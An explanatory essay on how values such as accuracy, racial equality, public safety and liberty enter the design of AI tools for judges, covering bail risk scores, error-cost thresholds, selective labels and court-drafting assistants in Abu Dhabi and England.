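# Choosing the Values of AI Tools for Judges: Accuracy, Racial Equality, Public Safety, Justice and the Rule of Law

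## What do AI tools do in courts, and where do values enter their design?

AI tools for judges are computer systems that help courts prepare or decide cases. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss a court date. Others read case files, research the law, recommend decisions and draft judgments. A judge normally makes the final decision. But long before a judge sees the tool, the people who build it decide what it should aim for, which mistakes matter most and what it may not do. These are choices about public safety, liberty, racial equality, justice and the rule of law, and the builders make them even if they don't think about them. Value specification means stating these choices in a form that engineers can build and test.

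### Scores and drafts

A risk assessment tool uses statistics to score how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. The two most prominent American examples are COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). COMPAS is made by a private company, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which has published little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. The PSA combines nine factors into a score that courts use before trial. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

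These descriptions come from *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools. The term "AI" can mislead here, because most risk tools in use rely on fairly old statistics, in which a researcher decides the shape of the formula beforehand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working tool, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses advanced machine learning, in which the computer finds the shape of the formula in the data. This difference matters less for values than it might seem, because somebody has to choose what the tool predicts, whether it is a nine-item checklist or a neural network.

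The other kind of tool is the assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky described a test of one such model, Claude Opus 4. He gave it the written arguments and main precedents in *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked at the hearing. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be a better advocate than most who appear there, although *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that the model sometimes missed the point of a question. Advocacy is easier than advising a judge in one respect, because an advocate argues for whichever side has hired her, while a model that recommends a decision needs some basis for preferring one side to the other.

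### Abu Dhabi and England

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in this direction. On 28 September 2026, its Judicial Department began using the first phase of an AI judicial platform. The newspaper Al-Ittihad reports that this phase includes a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts (*Abu Dhabi Judicial Department begins live operation of the first phase of the AI judicial platform*, 2026). It analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments, citing legislation and earlier rulings. Its recommendations do not bind the judge or prosecutor, who makes the final decision. The department's aims are accuracy, speed and consistency, according to an Emarat Al Youm article with the same headline (2026). The department plans to extend the platform in phases over 18 months. The platform is meant to eventually cover the full judicial workflow, according to Khaleej Times'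 *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026).

Eleven days after that launch, on 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set different limits in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement commits judges to a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI will support judicial decision-making but not replace it. *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that the statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have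 no access to the web.

The pilots behind the statement were modest. They covered summarising, transcription, redaction, rewriting in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents and administrative work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). They also measured how much human checking the outputs needed. Separately, the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*).

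Both systems keep a human in charge, but they disagree about drafting. When a judge receives a recommended decision with a finished draft of the reasons, Abu Dhabi considers her still independent because she is free to adopt, amend or reject it. The English statement protects the judge's reasoning as well as the result, so it would probably rule out a machine-written draft of the reasons. The tasks on the English list also involve value choices. A chronology leaves some events out, and a summary of a bail application might open with the defendant's record or with his job.

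### One bail tool, choice by choice

The choices are easier to see in a risk assessment tool, where most of them are expressed as numbers. Suppose a county commissions a tool to advise judges on whom to release before trial.

The builders of a risk assessment tool first choose which outcome it will predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name rearrest, failure to appear in court and a new conviction as the usual choices. Predicting missed court dates helps the court run its cases, while predicting rearrest is meant to protect the public. Rearrest is only a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of reoffending, which is not directly observed. The police sometimes arrest innocent people and fail to arrest others who have committed crimes. A conviction is better evidence of a crime, but it takes longer and leaves out every offence that prosecutors could not prove. If the builders count only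 arrests for violent crime, they have decided that the risk of a shoplifting arrest is no reason to hold someone in jail.

Values also enter through the choice of data. Historical records reflect the biases of the institutions that made them, and they may include few people from some groups. Choosing which years and places the records come from therefore also means choosing which policing practices become the tool's baseline. The records are also incomplete, because the county knows what released defendants went on to do but can only guess what detained defendants would have done if released.

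Choosing a tool's inputs also involves values, because a fact can predict well and still be a bad reason for a decision. Common inputs include age, current charges and criminal history, and some tools add employment. A builder might accept that unemployed defendants are rearrested more often but still leave employment out, believing that nobody should stay in jail for being out of work. Risk tools leave out race, but other inputs can still carry its influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of age, which correlates with race in American criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out gender can make a tool overpredict reoffending by women, because it treats a woman as if she were a man with the same record.

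Calculating the score also involves a choice between precision and simplicity. The PSA's makers seem to have rounded its weights to whole numbers, which makes the score slightly less precise but lets a clerk add it up by hand and a defence lawyer check it. A more complicated model might predict better, though the evidence for that in criminal justice is mixed, and it would be harder to explain to someone held in jail because of its score.

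To see what errors the tool makes, suppose the county tries it on 1,000 defendants, releases them all regardless of their score, and waits to see what happens. The figures are invented.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Low risk | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A false positive is a person whom the tool classes as high risk but who would not have been rearrested. The false positive rate divides the number of false positives by the number of all people who would not have been rearrested, which gives 180 out of 800, or 22.5%. A false negative is a person whom the tool classes as low risk but who is rearrested. The false negative rate divides the number of false negatives by the number of all people who are rearrested,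 which gives 80 out of 200, or 40%. The 180 false positives also make up 60% of the 300 defendants classed as high risk. Some people quote that figure as the false positive rate, but it is a share of the people classed as high risk, not of the people who would not have been rearrested.

When judges use such a tool, each false positive is someone who may sit in jail for no purpose, and each false negative is someone the judge may release and the police then arrest again. Builders who make the tool right as often as possible are still weighing these errors against each other, because they are treating them as equally bad. By that standard, the tool in the table, which is right about 740 people, is worse than one that calls everybody low risk, which would be right about 800 but miss every rearrest. So somebody has to set an error-cost ratio, the number of false positives that are as bad as one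 false negative.

The choice of threshold depends on that ratio. The raw output of most tools is a probability, and the threshold is the level above which the tool classes a person as high risk. Suppose the table reflects a threshold of 25% and the county raises it to 40%, so that only 120 people count as high risk, of whom 60 are rearrested. False positives fall from 180 to 60, and false negatives rise from 80 to 140. The change spares two people a needless label for each additional rearrest it misses. If *r* is the error-cost ratio, the weighted total of errors is 180 + 80*r* at the lower threshold and 60 + 140*r* at the higher, and the two are equal when *r* is 2. A county that insists on the lower threshold is therefore treating one missed rearrest as at least as bad as two needless labels, even if no one there has said so. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative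 rather than empirical, and they ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others.

The builders may also impose a fairness constraint, a requirement that some measure come out alike for different groups, such as Black and white defendants. They can remove the correlations with race from the data beforehand, or they can fit the model under the constraint, so that the computer looks for the most accurate formula that satisfies it. Either way, the builders need to specify the measure, and plausible measures can conflict. The long dispute over COMPAS is about this conflict.

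Finally, the builders choose what the judge sees on her screen, which might be a probability of 65%, the words "high risk", or a recommendation to detain. A label doesn't show the threshold, so a judge who sees only the label doesn't learn how much risk the builders thought was too much. The screen could also list the inputs, which would let her notice if the tool had counted a charge the prosecutor has since dropped. The judge has information that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish case-specific facts that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse, from noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. She may also care about deterrence or retribution, which no forecast of rearrest measures. How strongly the builders design the screen to steer her towards the score depends on whether they expect her to depart from it because of case-specific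 facts, noise, or these other aims.

### Specification and assurance

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems conform to human values, had met this problem in a general form before lawyers took it up. Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) applied the alignment framing to courts in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*. They ask how to align advanced judicial AI with any goals and values reliably enough for legal systems to use it, and set aside why a judicial system ought to have particular values, such as fairness or non-discrimination. From the AI safety literature they take specification and assurance, two considerations they think earlier discussion of such systems had neglected.

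Specification means stating what the system should aim at and respect, and assurance means checking that the system does what was specified. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides alignment in nearly the same way, into the normative problem of deciding how an AI system ought to behave and the technical problem of making sure it does.

A specification for the bail tool might require it to predict arrest for a violent offence within six months of release, without using race, postcode or employment. The tool would count one false negative as two false positives and keep the false positive rates of Black and white defendants within three percentage points of each other. It would show the judge the probability and the inputs. Assurance would then mean following released defendants for six months, counting arrests for violent offences, and repeating the count when the county's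 policing or population changes.

The distinction helps identify the fault when something goes wrong. A tool may forecast rearrest as specified and still mislead the court if rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending. More testing against the same specification won't reveal that problem. Or the specification may be sound but the tool may fail to meet it, perhaps because the builders fitted it to one county and sold it to another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists criminal justice among the fields with real examples of value misalignment, where algorithms fell short of principles such as equal treatment before the law. It adds that the fault sometimes lay in how people used the algorithms. A specification that covers only the formula, and not what the judge sees on screen, would miss faults in how the tool is used.

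It may not be possible to set aside completely the question of which values to choose. An engineer can't build "be fair" into a tool without making it more specific, and when she turns it into three percentage points on a particular error rate, she takes a position on what fairness is. Winter and colleagues' framing seems best read as a division of labour, in which someone with authority chooses the values and someone else works out how to state and check them, though the two jobs will overlap.

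Specifications for LLM assistants leave more to interpretation, because they consist largely of ordinary sentences. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that alignment and jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases, share a structure because both try to shape a powerful actor's future decisions by specifying and interpreting language. An instruction to "cite the relevant authorities" leaves the model to decide which authorities are relevant, much as a statute leaves such questions to a judge.

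Assurance is harder here too. Court records show whether a defendant came back to court, while the legal correctness of an opinion is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, intrinsically difficult to measure. A clerk in Abu Dhabi could check that every ruling cited in a draft judgment exists, but two good judges might disagree about whether the draft gave too little weight to the defendant's youth. The English rule that judges must verify each output puts most of the burden of assurance on them. A steering group under the lead judge for AI also assesses new tools and uses before they can proceed.

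### Two kinds of conflict

Some of the bail tool's conflicts are trade-offs, where more of one value means less of another. Lowering the threshold, for example, makes the public somewhat safer but takes away some people's liberty. Refusing to use employment is also a trade-off if it makes the predictions worse. For each trade-off, the builders have to decide how much of one value to give up for a given amount of the other, as with the two-for-one rate above. People will disagree about the rate, but they can at least see what they disagree about. A better predictor makes the trade-off less severe because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

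A tension within a value is a conflict between two defensible readings of the same value. In the gender example, one person holds that equality means applying the same formula to men and women. Another holds that it means being equally accurate about both, which may require the formula to take gender into account. Telling the builders to give equality more weight doesn't help, because both people are arguing for equality. The builders need to know which reading to use, or how to combine the two, and they can't learn that from the arrest records. Consistency, which Abu Dhabi wants from its platform, can also be read in two ways. It may mean that defendants with the same charge and the same record get the same sentence, or that each defendant's particular circumstances get the same attention, and a program that drafts judgments will lean towards one or the other.

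## What is an accurate tool accurate about?

Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department gives accuracy as the first aim of its platform. Like consistency, accuracy can mean more than one thing, though this may be less obvious. A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens, but a bail tool forecasts only one kind of recorded event, which its builders choose. They must also decide how to treat defendants whose outcome nobody could observe. For many legal decisions, there is no later event to compare with the decision.

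### Four things a bail tool can predict

Suppose one man is homeless, is charged with shoplifting and has missed court three times, while another has a steady job and a fixed address and is charged with beating his partner. A tool that predicts missed court dates would probably rank the first man as the greater risk, while a tool that predicts arrest for violence would probably rank the second man higher. Both tools could be accurate, and both might label what they predict "risk". *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) notes that most pretrial tools claim to measure "risk", which can mean any of several outcomes.

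Rearrest for any offense is the broadest choice of outcome, and it counts an arrest for drug possession the same as an arrest for robbery. Builders may still like it because it is common, which gives them more cases for estimating a formula. Violent rearrest is closer to what most people mean by public safety, but it is rarer, so the estimates are less reliable. A tool that predicts only violent rearrest also leaves out burglary.

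Courts record missed court dates themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies that use such outcomes, because the count doesn't rise and fall with police resources. But missed dates don't measure danger, and they include defendants who fled the state as well as those whose night shift ran late.

Of the possible measures of reoffending, conviction requires the most proof. In *A Fairness Scale for Real-Time Recidivism Forecasts*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) chose convictions over arrests for their model, on the grounds that people with a new conviction almost certainly did commit another crime. But convictions depend partly on bail. Movva cites two studies which found that detention before trial raises the chance of conviction. If two people face new charges on equal evidence, the one who waits in jail is therefore more likely to be recorded as a reoffender.

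### Rearrest and policing

People are normally rearrested only if they commit an offence and the police arrest them for it. Suppose judges release 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and in each neighbourhood 30 of them commit an offence within six months. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the 30, or 15 people. In the second they arrest a fifth, or 6 people. A tool that uses the neighbourhood, or anything that varies with it, will score people from the first at 15% and people from the second at 6%, and any check against arrest records will confirm both figures. The tool is accurate about arrests, but used as a measure of conduct it makes people from the first neighbourhood look two and a half times as dangerous as people from the second, though both groups offend at the same rate.

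Using convictions instead of arrests wouldn't fix this. If the courts convict two-thirds of the people arrested, the counts become 10 and 4, and the ratio stays the same. Counting only convictions can remove mistaken arrests from the data, but offences for which nobody was arrested would still be missing.

Movva objects that researchers treat arrest histories as fixed attributes of individuals, when they should be read as descriptions of how the police treat different groups. He cites a large study of traffic stops in which American police were more likely to stop, ticket and arrest Black drivers, and searched them on less evidence. He concludes that better fairness formulas can't fix such tools, which seems too strong if applied to every offence. The distortion is probably smaller for serious violence, which officers have less freedom to overlook, than for drug possession, where the number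 of arrests depends heavily on where officers search. Still, a county that chooses "any rearrest" makes its police force's priorities part of what the tool predicts. Where those priorities affect one race more harshly, they also change how much public safety appears to be lost by pursuing racial equality.

### The people whom judges detained

The invented county of 1,000 defendants learned its tool's error rates by releasing everybody, which real courts hardly ever do. Suppose instead that the county has only its old files, in which judges released 700 people and detained 300. The police rearrested 140 of the 700, or 20%. The other 300 were in jail, so their files show no rearrests, whatever they would have done if released. From these files, the county can tell only that the rearrest rate with all 1,000 released would have been somewhere between 14%, if none of the 300 would have been rearrested,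 and 44%, if all of them would have been.

The 20% may not apply to the detained group, because judges don't choose whom to detain at random and some of their reasons are not recorded in the file. For example, two young men might have the same age, charge and record, but one threatens a witness in the courthouse corridor. The judge detains him and releases the other, who stays out of trouble. The only outcome on file for this profile is a good one, so a formula fitted to the files will give a low risk score to the next man with the same profile who threatens a witness.

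Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) defines it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* as a problem in which the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve. It also arises outside the courts, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

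Builders have to assign some outcome to defendants who were never released, and Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much that choice matters. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 and trained models to predict missed court dates. The files do list an outcome for detained defendants, but it is misleading because jailers bring them to court. Only 0.01% of those denied bail failed to appear, through events such as escape or death. Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of treating these records, and applied them also to defendants who hadn't paid the bail a judge had set, since those people usually stay in jail too.

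| What the builders do with a detained defendant's record | What they have to assume |
|---|---|
| Keep the entry "appeared" | He would have come to court if released |
| Change it to "failed to appear" | The judge who detained him foresaw correctly |
| Leave the record out | Detained defendants are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave it out, but give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained | The data contain everything that influenced the judge |
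| Copy the usual outcome of the most similar released defendants | The measure of similarity captures what matters |

Nobody can verify any of these assumptions from the files. The choice among them shifted the predictions more than the choice among three types of model, although the two methods that leave records out gave nearly the same results. Each assumption also reflects a legal view. Keeping "appeared" credits a detained man with obedience when he had no choice. Changing it to "failed to appear" treats a past judge's suspicion as evidence, and a tool trained on it will recommend detaining similar people, whose records then enter the next round of training. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that these two assumptions could at least serve as lower and upper bounds. They also point out that a defendant can't rebut such an entry, because he can't show what he would have done if released.

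### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to get round the problem. Their data covered arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, and 758,027 of these led to a decision about release. They trained a model that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

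Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge, whose caseload is similar because of the random assignment, releases 80. The outcomes for the lenient judge's 90 are all on file. If the model then detains the ten of them it rates riskiest, 80 remain free, as many as the strict judge released, and a researcher can compare the two groups without guessing what anybody would have done. The method doesn't cover the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. For defendants like them, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about how far unrecorded facts had driven the judges' decisions.

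In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city couldn't have both in full. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The study measured "crime" mainly by missed court dates, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, so the 24.7% figure doesn't mean a quarter fewer robberies.

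The gains came from correcting how judges handled high-risk defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead of detaining the next riskiest people. Judges also seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people charged with minor offenses and detaining safer people charged with serious ones. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, perhaps because it applied their general policy more consistently.

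### Aims that the score leaves out

These results count as a criticism of judges only if the judges were trying to do what the model did. A judge who releases a teenager so that he can sit his exams may know that he is likely to miss court. If a researcher scores her on missed court dates alone, her decision looks like a bad forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs, meaning aims that matter to the decision-maker but are not part of the measure of success.

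They reduced the problem by choosing bail, where the law narrows what judges may consider, and they checked that the gains held even if judges had wanted to favour defendants with jobs or spouses. Neither step would help much with sentencing, where judges properly consider retribution and deterrence. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes another approach, which is to score how bad each final outcome is and how bad detention itself is. This makes omitted aims explicit, but somebody has to choose the scores.

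The research leaves unclear how narrow the New York law was. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the decision as depending on whether a defendant would fail to appear. If the second description is right, a measure that includes rearrests penalizes judges for neglecting a risk that it wasn't their job to assess.

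This matters for Rambachan and Ludwig's own findings, which use a test that Rambachan (2024) set out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. Under this test, a judge is making systematic mistakes if no set of preferences, together with any private information, could make her decisions consistent with correct predictions of risk. The test requires a contestable assumption that some recorded facts affect her decision only through her forecast. If every fact could also affect how much she minds detaining someone, no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake.

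Among the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 20% failed the test when the outcome was a missed court date. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed date or a rearrest as the outcome, at least 64% failed, though the judges and their decisions were the same. These figures are minimums because the test identifies only judges whose decisions no permitted preference could explain. Judges reacted too little to differences in risk, and their worst errors all concerned defendants with the highest or lowest risk, most often Black defendants.

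### What later estimates did to the headline figures

Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who made these mistakes. The result depended on the error-cost ratio, which here reflects how bad they assumed it was to detain someone who would have come to court. For most of the ratios they tried, the rule did better than the judges, but over one range it did no better or did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the results of replacing every judge, including the good forecasters, depend on policy preferences. The later work therefore supports the claim that some judges forecast badly more strongly than the claim that a model would do better than judges as a whole.

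The 2018 simulations had to assume a lot about the people in jail, as a separate analysis shows. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) uses figures for New York judges from the same years and relies on little more than the random assignment of cases. It estimates how many detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had released everybody. For Black defendants the range is 30.8% to 67.9%, compared with 32.9% among those whom judges did release. For white defendants it is 31.9% to 79.2%, compared with 26.9%. The detained group may have been hardly riskier than the people released, or two to three times as risky. For a milder reform, in which stricter judges release as many people as the most lenient tenth do, the same assumptions put no limits on the misconduct rate of the extra people released. These ranges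 suggest treating "up to 41.9%" as the far end of what is plausible, though they don't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, whose main comparison uses people with known outcomes.

Evidence from other tools is mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did better, and in their review Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report signs that these judges made better use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. They also describe a comparison in which the Public Safety Assessment, used alone, misclassified more defendants than judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Whether an algorithm outperforms judges may depend on the model, the judges and the outcome measured.

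### When there is no record to check

Despite these difficulties, a forecast of rearrest can turn out right or wrong. It is harder to test a sentence. Suppose a drafting tool proposes three years for a burglar and the judge imposes four. If the burglar never offends again, that doesn't show four years was correct, because the sentence may also have been meant to give him what he deserved. A disputed reading of a statute is even harder to test. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. Even a perfect prediction can leave those judgments open, so calling a tool accurate about them requires a standard other than predictive accuracy.

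Appeals are the legal system's own standard for whether a decision was correct. If a higher court reverses a decision, a builder can label it wrong and find out why from the higher court's reasons. But appeals suffer from a version of the selective labels problem. The losing side decides whether to appeal, often based on its money and its lawyer's advice, so many mistaken decisions are never reviewed. When a court upholds a sentence, it may mean only that the sentence fell within an acceptable range. Higher courts also change their minds. When a later ruling displaces an earlier one, the first court may have erred or the law may have changed, and a label of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show which. Steging and Zbiegień cite their own earlier work on overturned decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, where models behaved differently depending on how the researchers labelled such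 cases.

A builder could instead give the same file to several judges and score the tool by how often it matches the majority. Judges who sit together often agree. In criminal appeals in São Paulo, according to figures in Kolesár and colleagues, a judge from the most lenient tenth and a judge from the rest voted differently in about 4% of cases. But judges on a panel may influence one another, and judges who sit alone seem to agree less. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reviews research that found substantial variation between judges given similar cases, with some imposing stricter bail conditions than others even after researchers allowed for the recorded facts. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* attributes such differences to psychological, political, economic and moral biases. Using the majority view averages out some of these differences, but the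 tool also scores higher for sharing any bias that most judges have.

The New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so a tool rated on agreement with them would score higher if it did the same. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule using only two facts best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the judges who took part. A crude tool built on those two facts might also score well on agreement while ignoring most of what judges say they consider.

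Retired judges or law professors can assess a draft's reasoning as well as its result, which is an advantage of expert rating. Their ratings depend on what they are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels that record a fact from labels that record a judgment, and warns against training a system on factual labels if it will be used to make judgments. An expert who ticks boxes for "cites the leading case" and "mentions the defendant's youth" has recorded facts about the draft. If the builder asks her whether the sentence is right, she has to rely on her own view of what punishment is for, and a colleague with a different view may rate the same draft lower. When raters answer questions like this, the choice of raters largely determines the tool's values.

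The three standards will mostly lead to the same answer when the law is clear, such as when a claimant has sued a year after the deadline and no exception applies. Experiments that score language models against the written law depend on such cases. The standards may well lead to different answers on the burglar's sentence. The appeal court would uphold anything from two years to five, most local judges would give four, and a panel of experts might split over whether he should go to prison at all.

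## How much risk justifies taking away someone's liberty?

Suppose a tool forecasts arrests for violence as accurately as any tool could, and it gives a man awaiting trial a 30% chance of such an arrest if he is released. The judge still has to decide whether 30% is enough to keep him in jail. No court has convicted him of the charge, and there is a 70% chance that he would not be arrested for violence if she released him.

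American courts originally detained defendants mainly to make sure they came to trial. In the 1970s, legislatures began to authorise detention for public safety, which federal courts and at least 40 states now consider (Dobbie and Yang, *The US Pretrial System*, 2021). In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted such detention where the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. But the doctrine doesn't specify how to weigh the two, as Stevenson and Mayson point out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*.

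### From error costs to a threshold

Write C_FP for the harm of a false positive, here a person who sits in jail although he would have stayed out of trouble. Write C_FN for the harm of a false negative, a person who goes free and commits the offence. If his chance of offending is *p*, releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Detention is the less costly choice when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

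*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the builders can set a threshold without putting a price on either error.

| One missed offence is as bad as | Detain when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| ten needless detentions | 1/11, or 9% |
| two needless detentions | 1/3, or 33% |
| one needless detention | 1/2, or 50% |
| half a needless detention | 2/3, or 67% |
| a tenth of a needless detention | 10/11, or 91% |

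The 33% row agrees with the result from the invented county. There, thresholds of 25% and 40% were equally good at an error-cost ratio of two, because the police rearrested a third of the people whose risk fell between those thresholds.

Some researchers instead infer the ratio from the number of errors of each kind. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical parole tool that wrongly predicts failure for 200 men and wrongly predicts success for 400. The paper takes this to mean that a false positive counts as twice as bad as a false negative. For women the tool makes 200 errors of each kind, so the two count as equally bad, although the false positive and false negative rates are 40% for both sexes. The ratios differ only because more of the men fail on parole. In the invented county, a threshold of 25% means accepting three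 needless detentions to stop one rearrest among people right at the threshold, while the totals of 180 and 80 errors suggest a ratio of 2.25. An official who asks for "three to one" needs to say whether she means the ratio at the threshold or the ratio of total errors.

The formula also assumes that correct decisions do no harm. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) derives a more general threshold that gives a separate value to each of the four outcomes, including detaining someone who would have offended. That person also loses his job and his freedom, and the law presumes him innocent too. If jail does harm D to everyone detained, and the offence does harm H to its victim, detention is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than D/H. If the jail term is half as bad as the offence, the threshold is 50%, not the 33% in the table, and if jail is worse than the offence, no risk is high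 enough to justify detention.

### Does jail prevent crime?

The formula assumes that detention prevents the offence and causes no later ones. The most informative evidence on this is a 2018 study that Dobbie and Yang wrote with Jacob Goldin, covering more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Like the New York bail study, it relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. The researchers found that detention lowered the chance of rearrest before the case ended by 18.9 percentage points but raised it afterwards by 12.1 points, offsetting almost two-thirds of the reduction. Detention also made defendants 15.6 points less likely to miss a court date. But detained defendants were 14 points more likely to be convicted, mostly because more of them pleaded guilty, and 9.4 points less likely to have a formal job three or four years later. The researchers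 suspect that the lost jobs explain some of the later crime.

A builder can adjust the threshold to account for the later crimes that detention causes. If detention raises the chance of a later offence by 12 percentage points, and a later offence is as bad as an earlier one, the 9% threshold rises to about 20%, while the 91% threshold rises only to 92%. The correction matters most to people who care most about safety, because they must give later crimes the same heavy weight they give earlier ones.

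The 12-point figure applies only to defendants about whom judges disagree, roughly 13% of the sample, who tended to face minor or nonviolent charges, so it gives little guidance about defendants whom every judge would detain. In *Locked up and awaiting trial*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025) studied three jail systems in two states and found that a week or more in detention raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50%. That would raise a 20% chance to about 27%. They adjusted statistically for differences between detained and released people, which leaves more room for hidden differences than using the random assignment of judges does.

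New York's bail reform suggests that the effect depends on the defendant. The state barred judges from setting bail or detaining people for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State* compares people released under the new law with similar people who had faced bail or detention before it. Over 50 months in New York City, 57% of the released group were rearrested, compared with 66% of the comparison group, while 20% and 25% respectively were rearrested for a violent felony. Outside the city, the change made no difference overall. But across the state, release tended to reduce rearrest among people with no recent criminal history and to increase it among people who had one, especially those recently arrested for a violent felony.

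So detention may work better on the people whom a tool scores as risky, but a risk score can't show whether it would work on any one of them, because the score estimates only what a person would do if released, not what he would do if detained. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types by how they would respond to cash bail. "Safe" defendants would avoid rearrest with or without it, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only if bail were not imposed, and "backlash" defendants only if it were. Of two men with a 40% risk score, one could be preventable and the other hopeless, and bail would protect people only from the first.

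Imai and colleagues propose scoring the expected results of both decisions, with an extra penalty for bail that turns out to be unnecessary. Nobody can observe both results for the same person, so the estimates depend on knowing everything that influenced the judge. Their Utah data come unusually close to this because judges there decided without a hearing, from paper files that the researchers also had.

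### Blackstone's ten to one

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is at least ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a similar figure, 95%, as a rough equivalent of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A county that detains people at a 9% risk reverses Blackstone's ratio, because it treats a mistaken release as about ten times as bad as a mistaken detention.

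The county isn't necessarily wrong, because bail decisions differ from verdicts. If a judge releases a man who then attacks somebody, there is a new victim, whereas the crime has already happened when a guilty man escapes conviction. That is a reason to count false negatives more heavily than Blackstone did. Detention before trial is also usually shorter than a prison sentence and carries no finding of guilt, though it seems to make a conviction more likely.

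Another difference is a reason to set the threshold higher. Blackstone's guilty man deserves his punishment, but nobody at a bail hearing is guilty of the crime that the tool predicts. Stevenson and Mayson note that the government doesn't claim a detainee deserves to be in jail, and that the law classes his detention as regulation, not punishment. So jailing a man who would have offended isn't correct in the way that convicting a guilty man is, and a threshold set as if jailing him did no harm will be too low.

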